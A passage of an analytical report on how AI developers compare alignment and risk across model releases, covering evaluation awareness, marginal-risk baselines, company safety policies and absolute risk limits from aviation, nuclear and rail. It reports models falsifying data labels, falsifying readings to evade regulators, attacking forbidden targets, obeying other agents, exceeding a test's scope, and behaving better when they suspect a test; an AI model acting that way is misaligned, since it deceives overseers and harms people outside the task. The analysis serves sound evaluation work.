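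The coding simulation for Astra was less convincing. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. A judge comparing simulated and original versions of the same task picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, whereas it would pick a perfect simulation 50% of the time.

A simple calculation shows how much this difference in awareness could affect the comparison. Assume that a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and that the two models are otherwise identical. If a is the share of tasks in which a model recognizes the test, then:

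apparent ratio = (1 − a for the new model) ÷ (1 − a for the old model)

For Astra and Sol, this ratio is 0.904 ÷ 0.972, or 0.93. Awareness would make Astra look 7% better, far less than the reported 53%. OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model showed signs of awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

Both checks rely on models writing down their suspicions that they are being tested. If Astra silently recognized the test in about half of the tasks and Sol almost never did, that difference alone could explain the whole reduction. There is no direct evidence of this, but it is harder to rule out because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

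Awareness of being evaluated was a greater problem in tests by Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI models. In a simulated research job, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol did so in 36 of 100, so Astra's rate was more than 99% lower. But Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests, and in 50.6% when it reasoned at greatest length. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

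Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve behavior. An earlier study, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, at first found that GPT-5 deceived less often in samples where it recognized an alignment test. After the researchers improved their graders, they found that this pattern came mostly from differences between the test scenarios. Within most scenarios, awareness and deception had no significant relationship. A high awareness rate is therefore a reason to doubt a low misbehavior rate, but it doesn't show that the low rate is false.

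### Disputes over Astra's improvement

Critics outside OpenAI doubt that Astra is better aligned than Sol. They point out that Astra improved most in tests resembling a recent security incident, in which earlier OpenAI models seriously misbehaved while attempting difficult hacking exercises. In one such test, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In another, Sol followed improper instructions from other agents in 52% of runs and Astra in none. In the replayed coding tasks, however, serious flags fell only by half. The critics see this difference as a sign that OpenAI fixed particular failures without changing the tendency behind them.

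OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to target the hacking test, and that it wrote several of its other alignment tests after Astra's training was complete, so Astra can't have been trained on those. But its training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in general, and OpenAI presents the results as some evidence that the effect carried over to new situations.

The pattern could also come from selection. OpenAI designed the hacking test around a known failure and chose the hardest problems, so Sol's rate was likely to be high, which left room for a large drop. Replayed tasks are a fairer sample of ordinary work, so we would expect a smaller improvement there whether or not OpenAI had fixed the underlying tendency. The critics' evidence is a good reason to trust the 53% more than the 100%, but it doesn't show that Astra is secretly as misaligned as Sol.

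The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got less favorable results when it gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. This shows that Astra can still misbehave seriously, but the published results include no matching rate for its predecessor, Sol, so they don't show whether Astra misbehaves less often. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

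### Changes in what counts

Even a good comparison can go out of date when a developer changes its graders or categories. In Apollo's GPT-5 study, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of runs on average across 24 test scenarios, and its predecessor o3 in 5.12%. Apollo had tightened the definition of deception in one scenario, which lowered GPT-5's rate there from 57% to 2.1%. If each scenario counted equally, this change alone lowered GPT-5's average by about 2.3 percentage points. Comparing GPT-5's new average with a figure for o3 under the old definition would therefore have overstated the improvement.

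One scenario also had a result in the opposite direction from the average. When given a strongly worded goal, GPT-5 falsified readings to protect its organization from regulators in 21% of runs, compared with 1% for o3.

OpenAI has made several changes of this kind. In the GPT-5.6 card, it merged its hate and harassment tests into one and said its severity levels for coding misbehavior were not directly comparable with earlier ones. For Astra, it updated some alignment tests within weeks of the release. Such changes can improve the measurements, and it would make little sense to keep a poor grader just to preserve a trend. Developers can restore comparability by running the older models again under the new rules. OpenAI does this for many of its tests, so comparisons within one system card are usually sounder than comparisons between two cards.

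### How Anthropic compares its models

Anthropic relies heavily on an automated behavioral audit, in which an AI judge scores transcripts of a model's behavior in a wide range of test situations. It has also used replay. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes an evaluation of destructive actions based on regenerated replies.

Anthropic often compares a new model with several others, not just its direct predecessor. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's cards for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 show why the choice of comparison model matters.

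| New model | Compared with | Result on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Better on most measures |
| Sonnet 5 | Recent Opus and Mythos models | Worse |
| Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 | Better |
| Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Slightly worse |

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 behaved better than the previous Mythos model but worse than Opus 5, which was already available. Reporting only the improvement would have been truthful, but customers would not have learned that they could already use a better-behaved model.

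The audit's scores are harder to interpret than a count of flags. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the Mythos Preview results, gives that model a score of about 1.4 for misaligned behavior on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. An average of 1.4 could mean that 40% of transcripts scored 2 and the rest scored 1. It could also mean that about 4% scored 10 and the rest scored 1, which would be far more alarming. A developer could distinguish these cases by reporting the share of transcripts that scored above some threshold.

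*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's November system card for Mythos 5.2, which compares evaluation awareness across four models. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

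This method can detect awareness that a model never puts into words, an advantage over OpenAI's reading of the chain of thought. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. Under the same extreme assumption as before, that a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, the rise in awareness from 32% to 43% would make Mythos 5.2's misbehavior rate look 16% lower than Opus 5's (0.57 ÷ 0.68 = 0.84) with no real improvement. A small gain between these two models on the audit would therefore be weak evidence of improvement, though a drop of half or more in the misbehavior rate would be harder to attribute to awareness alone.

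Outside tests can also disagree with the developer's. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes business simulations by the testing company Andon Labs, in which Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The ratio is 2.25, but with so few runs its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.95 to 5.3. That range narrowly includes 1, so chance could explain the difference. The simulations also test a narrow kind of conduct, and a model could do worse on them than its predecessor while matching it on a broad audit.

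*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic gives more information on model comparisons than OpenAI or Google did in the cards it reviewed. But some of the main results depend on internal tests that outsiders can't repeat.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment in new ones is unlikely. This is reasonable while models change gradually, but the report notes that the argument could fail if a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale, or if evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

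A security test by AISI shows how hard it can be to explain an improvement. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. The usual security safeguards were off. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training could be the cause, or the newer models may have recognized the test.

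Counting how often each model mentions a test can't settle that disagreement. Apollo's GPT-5 study proposed two more direct experiments. Researchers could make some versions of a scenario look more obviously like a test than others, or insert or suppress thoughts about testing in the model's reasoning. If the newer model misbehaved just as rarely when it had no reason to suspect a test, training would be the better explanation.

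## Can comparison with other models let risk rise unnoticed?

OpenAI's serious coding misbehavior rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and fell again with GPT-6 Astra. Comparing each model with the one before it shows which of the two is safer, but not how far a whole series has moved. The same problem arises when a developer judges a model by the risk it adds to a world that already contains other models. This added amount is its marginal risk:

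marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk under the baseline

In a hypothetical trial, volunteers complete a dangerous laboratory task 5% of the time without AI, 20% of the time with the best existing model, and 22% of the time with a new one. The new model's absolute risk is 22%. Its marginal risk is 17 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 2 points compared with the existing model. Both marginal figures are correct, so a company could cite either one to describe the same model as a serious danger or as almost no change.

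### From open-weight models to company policies

Marginal risk became a central idea in the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Critics had warned that criminals could use these models for cyberattacks, fraud or biological weapons. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) answered that a list of possible misuses doesn't show how much danger open models add, and proposed asking what a criminal could already do with a search engine or a closed model and how well existing defenses would cope. They found that, for many kinds of misuse, existing research was insufficient to answer those questions.

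Asking for a control group was reasonable, but the difficulty began when the control included other AI models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but warns that doing so "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". It is especially critical of justifying each open-weight release by comparing it with the last one.

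Developers now use several baselines. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found four in use.

| Baseline | What the comparison can show | How it can hide a rise in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Whether the model adds to what people can do themselves | If the people may use current AI, their performance rises with each new model |
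| An earlier state of the world, such as 2023 | How much risk has grown since then | It hides little, but 2023 conditions become harder to reproduce |
| The company's previous model | What changed in one release | Small increases accumulate over many releases |
| A competitor's model | Whether this model gives anyone something new | One careless competitor raises the baseline for everybody |

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) divide baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can seem to add little risk even as the total risk becomes unacceptable.

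European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones. Their GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. If regulators applied this strictly, risk could never rise. The AI baselines are looser because developers may accept a small increase, and because a competitor can raise the baseline level of risk.

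### What the companies allow themselves

According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred at least implicitly to competitors' models by October 2025. The lead author is Sophie Williams of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), not the Williams who led OpenAI's simulation study. The clauses collected in the paper vary considerably in strength.

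OpenAI's policy was among the most explicit about comparison with other developers' models. If another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind allowed itself to lower the security around a model if publicly available models had similar capabilities and weaker security. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Under that definition, if two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would count as critical, because the scenario could occur with the other one. Microsoft and Amazon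 compared their models with existing tools, which could include other companies' models.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. By May 2025, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

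Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version as of December 2, lets the company argue that its own systems matter less in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic uses this argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. These rules make a decision to go ahead easier to criticize, but they don't set a limit on the risk.

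Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every company with "highly capable" models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall protection, delaying development if necessary. If Anthropic has such a model and is clearly ahead, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead.

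These promises may soon matter. "Highly capable" refers to a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic can meet if AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though it was uncertain. The promise about being ahead also covers models Anthropic is about to develop, so it could already apply, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

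Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a limit, neither a company nor outsiders can easily tell when risk has become unacceptable over a series of comparisons that each seemed acceptable.

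### Does holding back a model prevent anything?

The argument for marginal comparison is that withholding a model prevents no attack if terrorists can already download another that helps them at least as much. Withholding it also deprives students, doctors and security researchers of a useful tool. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A company that ignored its competitors could therefore give up a lot without making anybody safer.

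Williams and colleagues accept that this can be true, but only under certain conditions. The terrorist must know about the more dangerous model and be able to switch to it easily. Using both models must offer no advantage over using one, although two models with different strengths may do more harm together. The company must also judge its competitor correctly, which is hard because companies don't publish all their safeguards and struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections before it could determine whether the model needed them.

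The argument is much weaker for accidents, because they increase with use and a worse chatbot elsewhere doesn't protect a company's own users. Suppose a small company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 3 of every 10,000 conversations. A larger company's chatbot does so in 0.5 of every 10,000, over 100 million conversations a month. If the larger company relaxes its safeguards to match the smaller company's rate, the number of dangerous answers its users receive rises from 5,000 to 30,000 a month.

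It is weaker still for models that might escape human control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, where a second one could double the probability. If n developers each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

marginal risk of one developer = p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 3% and each developer's marginal risk is 0.98 points, almost the same as its absolute risk. The gap is much larger when each developer's risk is high. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argued that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another disagreed and gave the example of three developers at 80% each. If their chances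 of causing a catastrophe are independent, the total risk is 99.2%, but each developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 points, 31 times lower. Each could truthfully claim to add little to the total risk, and that claim would be most persuasive when the total was highest.

Williams and colleagues make a similar point with an analogy from liability law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill without its mine. Courts in some countries would still hold all of them liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness they caused together.

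Competitors can also justify one another's releases. Suppose two companies each allow themselves to release a model up to 10% more dangerous than the other's latest one, and they take turns using the full allowance. After ten releases, five from each company, the newest model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the one they started from, even though every release stayed within the 10% limit. If a company may also count models that its competitors are about to release, as Anthropic's 2025 clause allowed, two companies could each relax their safeguards in anticipation of the other's release.

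My invented examples assume the risks are known exactly, which makes marginal comparison look better than it is. In practice, a company under commercial pressure has to estimate them, and it has an incentive to think its competitor's safeguards are worse than they are. The argument for releasing a model that "adds nothing" is therefore most convincing when outsiders can check it. They can do so when the existing model is free to download, has no working safeguards and is just as useful for the same harmful task.

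In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI propose basing scrutiny of open-weight models on how capable they are relative to the best closed models. Open-weight models above that level get the most intensive checks, and those well below it get lighter ones. But comparing capability can miss risk, because a closed model's safeguards may keep people from using its most dangerous abilities. A weaker open model could therefore still give criminals abilities they didn't have before. A model could also move from the strictest category to the lightest simply because closed models improved.

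Tse and colleagues address part of this problem by testing what a model can do after someone has deliberately removed its safeguards, and by suspending releases that cross fixed red lines. They also recommend regular reviews of cumulative trends, because small increases in risk can compound across releases. These reviews have to come before the next release, since nobody can recall an open-weight model.

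### How ten small steps add up

Gradual increases are hard to notice because tests are too imprecise to detect them. Suppose a developer's first model receives 100 flags for serious misbehavior on a set of test tasks, and the true rate rises by 10% with each release. After n releases:

rate compared with the first model = 1.1ⁿ

For n = 10, this is 2.59. The table uses the interval formula for rare events and assumes that every count equals its expected value.

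| Release | Flags | Ratio to the previous model (95% interval) | Ratio to the first model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st after the original | 110 | 1.10 (0.84 to 1.44) | 1.10 (0.84 to 1.44) |
| 2nd | 121 | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.42) | 1.21 (0.93 to 1.58) |
| 3rd | 133 | 1.10 (0.86 to 1.41) | 1.33 (1.03 to 1.72) |
| 5th | 161 | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) | 1.61 (1.25 to 2.07) |
| 10th | 259 | 1.10 (0.92 to 1.31) | 2.59 (2.06 to 3.26) |

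Every interval in the third column includes 1, so the developer could truthfully report ten times in a row that it had found no significant increase. But the increase over the first model is already significant at the third release.

A larger test would help, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase, the developer would need about 1,650 flags from the old model and 1,810 from the new one. At the rate GPT-5.6 Sol received serious flags in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, each model would have to complete about 1.2 million tasks.

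OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with at least five models in between. At that pace, ten releases take less than two years.

Risk doesn't have to rise when each model is compared with the last. If models were 10% worse than their predecessors as often as they were 10% better, the rate would stay near its starting point, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. The rate rises steadily only if something keeps pushing it up, such as growing capability, which gives each model more ways to do damage, or commercial pressure to accept any result that isn't clearly worse.

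### Keeping the reference fixed

One common safeguard is to require proof that a new model isn't much worse, instead of accepting a lack of proof that it is. For example, a developer could require the top of the interval to stay below 1.25. The first step in the table would fail, because its interval extends to 1.44. This rule would stop a developer from passing a model by running a test too small to detect an increase. But with a large enough test, a true increase of 10% at each step would pass every time, and the rate would still rise 2.6-fold. Medical researchers call the same problem "biocreep". A drug slightly worse than the standard treatment wins approval and becomes the standard, and the next drug is then compared with it and can be slightly worse again.

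A developer can prevent small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed by testing the original model alongside each new one and limiting the total increase, for example to 25% above the original's rate. If each release raises the rate by 10%, the second release passes at 1.21 times the original rate, but the third fails at 1.33 times, even though its rate is only 10% above the second's.

Testing the first and last models together is better than multiplying the ratios from past reports, because the errors in those ratios accumulate. If each of the ten comparisons used a separate test with about 100 flags for the old model and 110 for the new one, the product would be 2.6, with an interval from about 1.1 to 6.1. Testing the first and last models together narrows the interval to about 2.1 to 3.3 and avoids errors from changes in graders and definitions.

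Fixed references become outdated. A model from 2023 might cause little damage in a long coding task because it gets stuck early, so comparing it with a current model would mostly measure the difference in capability. A developer can replace the reference and still limit how much worse later models can be than the original. If that limit is 25% and the new reference is 20% worse than the original, later models can be at most about 4% worse than the new reference (1.25 ÷ 1.20 = 1.04).

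Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in one part of its policy. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model that can do the specialist's work therefore meets the threshold even if last year's model could do it too. Anthropic can still use a moving baseline to help justify accepting the danger once it has recognized it.

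One company's cumulative limit also can't stop two companies from repeatedly exceeding each other's level of risk. Preventing that requires someone to track total risk across the industry, and Williams and colleagues consider a gradual rise plausible if no regulator or other body does so. A fixed reference doesn't show that the original model was safe enough either, because that requires an absolute limit.

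### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, a developer has fewer duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each type of risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control.

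The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out or have completed the chapter's full risk assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this knowledge for the developer's own models, but for other companies' models only if the developer has everything it would need to build them itself, including their parameters. There must also be no other good reason to consider the reference model's risks unacceptable.

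The developer then has to show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. It must also show that the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests of capability, apart from a negligible margin of error, and that no known difference in design, behavior or safeguards would foreseeably increase the risk. The developer can disregard a minor gain in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk, but it must allow a safety margin for uncertainty.

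For that risk, a developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations or give outside researchers free access to the model after release. If the new model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the safety report updates otherwise required every six months. It still has to do its own assessment of the model and report on it before release.

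These conditions are much stricter than most company clauses. They exclude nearly all of competitors' closed models, because an outside developer rarely knows enough about them. A more capable flagship model will seldom qualify, since it scores higher on the tests. The rule should mainly help with smaller or cheaper versions of models that have already gone through the full process.

The Code is more permissive about security against theft. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing comparison with open models for security, but found it less clear whether it allows comparison with competitors for safety. A company has some reason not to spend heavily to guard a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, although this again depends on the two being equally useful to a thief.

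The rule could still let risk rise gradually. Its conditions don't require the reference model to stay the same, so a model that qualified as similarly safe could apparently become the reference for the next one after completing its own assessment. If each model were 2% riskier than the last and the developer treated each increase as negligible, the tenth would be 22% riskier than the original (1.02¹⁰ = 1.22), and outside evaluators might not have tested any of the ten. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring developers to compare every exempted model with the last one that independent evaluators examined.

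## When should the limit be an absolute number?

When each model is compared with the one before it, only an absolute limit can show whether the first model was safe enough. Aviation, nuclear power and the railways have used absolute limits for decades, though many of those limits were originally based on comparisons.

### Aviation and nuclear power

In aviation, a system failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the number to British regulators who certified the supersonic airliner Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 kinds of system failure that could destroy it,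 and gave each an equal share of the risk:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The limit therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. An aircraft with 100 such kinds of failure, each exactly at the limit, would average one catastrophe every 10 million hours. The 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 was assumed for convenience, but the FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The FAA doesn't treat it as a target for accident rates. Meeting the limit is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. A stricter rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

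The US nuclear safety goals are set relative to other risks. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. If other accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 people a year, the limit for sudden deaths is 5 in 10 million, and it rises and falls with that accident rate.

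According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the commission considered 0.1% low enough that people would have no special concern about a nearby plant. It also wanted nuclear power to be about as safe as competing ways of generating electricity, or safer. In 1980, an advisory committee had proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two, for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. The committee cited an estimate that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills 10 to 200 people for the same output.

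The NRC also uses a benchmark of one severe core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If 100 reactors each just met this benchmark, they would together average one such accident a century. The commission uses these numbers to judge its regulations, but decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain for the numbers to serve as licensing standards.

### British regulation and European railways

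British regulators sort risks into three bands. They treat risks in the top band as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and usually ask for no further action on those in the bottom band. Whoever creates a risk in the middle band must reduce it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A document on tolerable risk from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains where the boundaries came from.

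| Annual risk of death | What it limits | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a large group of workers should face | About the highest risk that such groups already accept, for example in offshore oil or roofing |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a large industrial plant should impose on any member of the public | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the risk of dying in traffic at the time |
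| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | A public inquiry into a planned station, Hinkley Point C |
| 1 in a million | The boundary of the "broadly acceptable" band | About the risk of electrocution at home |

British roads have become much safer since then, but the 2020 nuclear rules, which Ziosi and colleagues cite, still set the limit at 1 in 10,000. A fixed limit can't drift upward as a series of comparisons can, but it can also stay the same after people have come to expect more safety.

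*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that the upper limits on risk "rarely bite". Construction workers had a fatality rate of 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000, less than a twentieth of the limit for workers. Most of the pressure to improve safety comes from the duty to keep reducing risks that fall between the upper and lower limits. Regulators also act on some risks below even the lower limit. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, but the HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because they put their tenants at higher than average risk.

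European railway engineers can use either a comparison or a number. CENELEC's *CLC/TR 50126-2* (2007) is a guide to the risk acceptance principles in the railway standard EN 50126-1, which include the GAMAB comparison described earlier and a numerical limit called MEM. MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children from 5 to 15, which it puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. It assumes that people live with about 20 technical systems and allows each system a twentieth of that rate:

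0.0002 ÷ 20 = 0.00001, or one death a year per 100,000 people

GAMAB is the stricter rule where the existing railway is already very safe, but unlike MEM, it can't be applied to a system with no predecessor. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) argued that deciding which risks are acceptable had become vital for railways because they were introducing so much new and complex technology.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

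*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed similar limits for the most advanced AI models. A risk threshold limits how likely a given harm can be. For example, a company might decide that a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain things. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the company has accepted.

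They recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company would first set the risk threshold, then model the steps from a capability to actual harm, and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company uses for most decisions. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not settle them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

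Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually set an absolute limit on the added risk. They point out that a 5% rise matters far more for heart attacks than for shark attacks. In a country with 100,000 heart-attack deaths and four shark-attack deaths a year, it would mean 5,000 more heart-attack deaths a year and one more shark-attack death every five years. Such a limit is again a rate difference, and setting it still requires deciding whether the baseline includes other companies' models.

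A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to look at an estimate and then declare it acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One suggested remedy is to divide the work, so that different assessors estimate how much a model helps with acquiring, with producing and with releasing a biological weapon.

The scope of a limit matters as much as its size. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. If a developer allowed each of 20 kinds of serious misbehavior in one reply per 10,000, as many as one reply in 500 could contain serious misbehavior.

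Copying another industry's number wouldn't settle what the limit for AI should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits from one per million years to one per 100 billion years. Some of that spread arises because the limits cover different things, but much of it is disagreement about how much risk is worth taking.

### Numbers proposed and adopted since 2025

The clearest numbers in recent AI law concern severity. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The definition sets no limit on how likely such an event may be.

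OpenAI's safety framework has the same gap. It describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probabilities, so Stelling and colleagues scored it 0% for stating a fully numerical risk tolerance. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also a number, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but it measures capability. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still found that thresholds in the field were largely qualitative or based on capabilities, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that nobody can enforce consistently.

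Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' wording into common minimum standards. For cyberattacks, they calculate:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without it

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, and 10% succeed. Each success does $5 million in damage, for a total of $500 million. With AI they make 1,500 attempts and 15% succeed, which raises the total by $625 million to $1.125 billion. A limit of $1 billion a year on added harm would allow the model to be released through a monitored public interface. If making the model free to download doubled the added harm to $1.25 billion, an open release would exceed the limit.

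The method makes companies' thresholds easier to compare, but its inputs are weak. The paper uses an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the harm from all cybercrime, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and describes its success rates and attack volumes as illustrative. It found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. For automated research, it suggests looking for a break in the trend of AI progress instead of estimating harm.

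### What does a "low" rate allow?

Developers sometimes report that a new model misbehaves more often than its predecessor but that absolute rates remain low. "Low" implies a limit, and readers can't check whether the model meets it unless the developer states it as a number. They also need to know how much people use the model.

Take the rate at which GPT-5.4 broke the rules on violence in ordinary ChatGPT use, which Williams and colleagues put at 13.7 per 100,000 replies. At a hypothetical one billion replies a day:

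1,000,000,000 × 13.7 ÷ 100,000 = 137,000 replies a day

That is about 50 million a year. If one in 100,000 of those replies contributed to an injury, the model would contribute to about 500 injuries a year. If each one contained working instructions for a biological weapon, nobody would call the rate low. A developer can work backward from the harm it is prepared to accept:

limit per reply = acceptable events per day ÷ replies per day

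At a billion replies a day, accepting one event a day means a limit of one in a billion replies, and accepting one a year means a limit of one in 365 billion. The limit per reply has to tighten as use grows, because twice as many replies at the same rate produce twice as many events.

### The cost of proof

Showing that a model meets a very low limit takes a very large test. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of r or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

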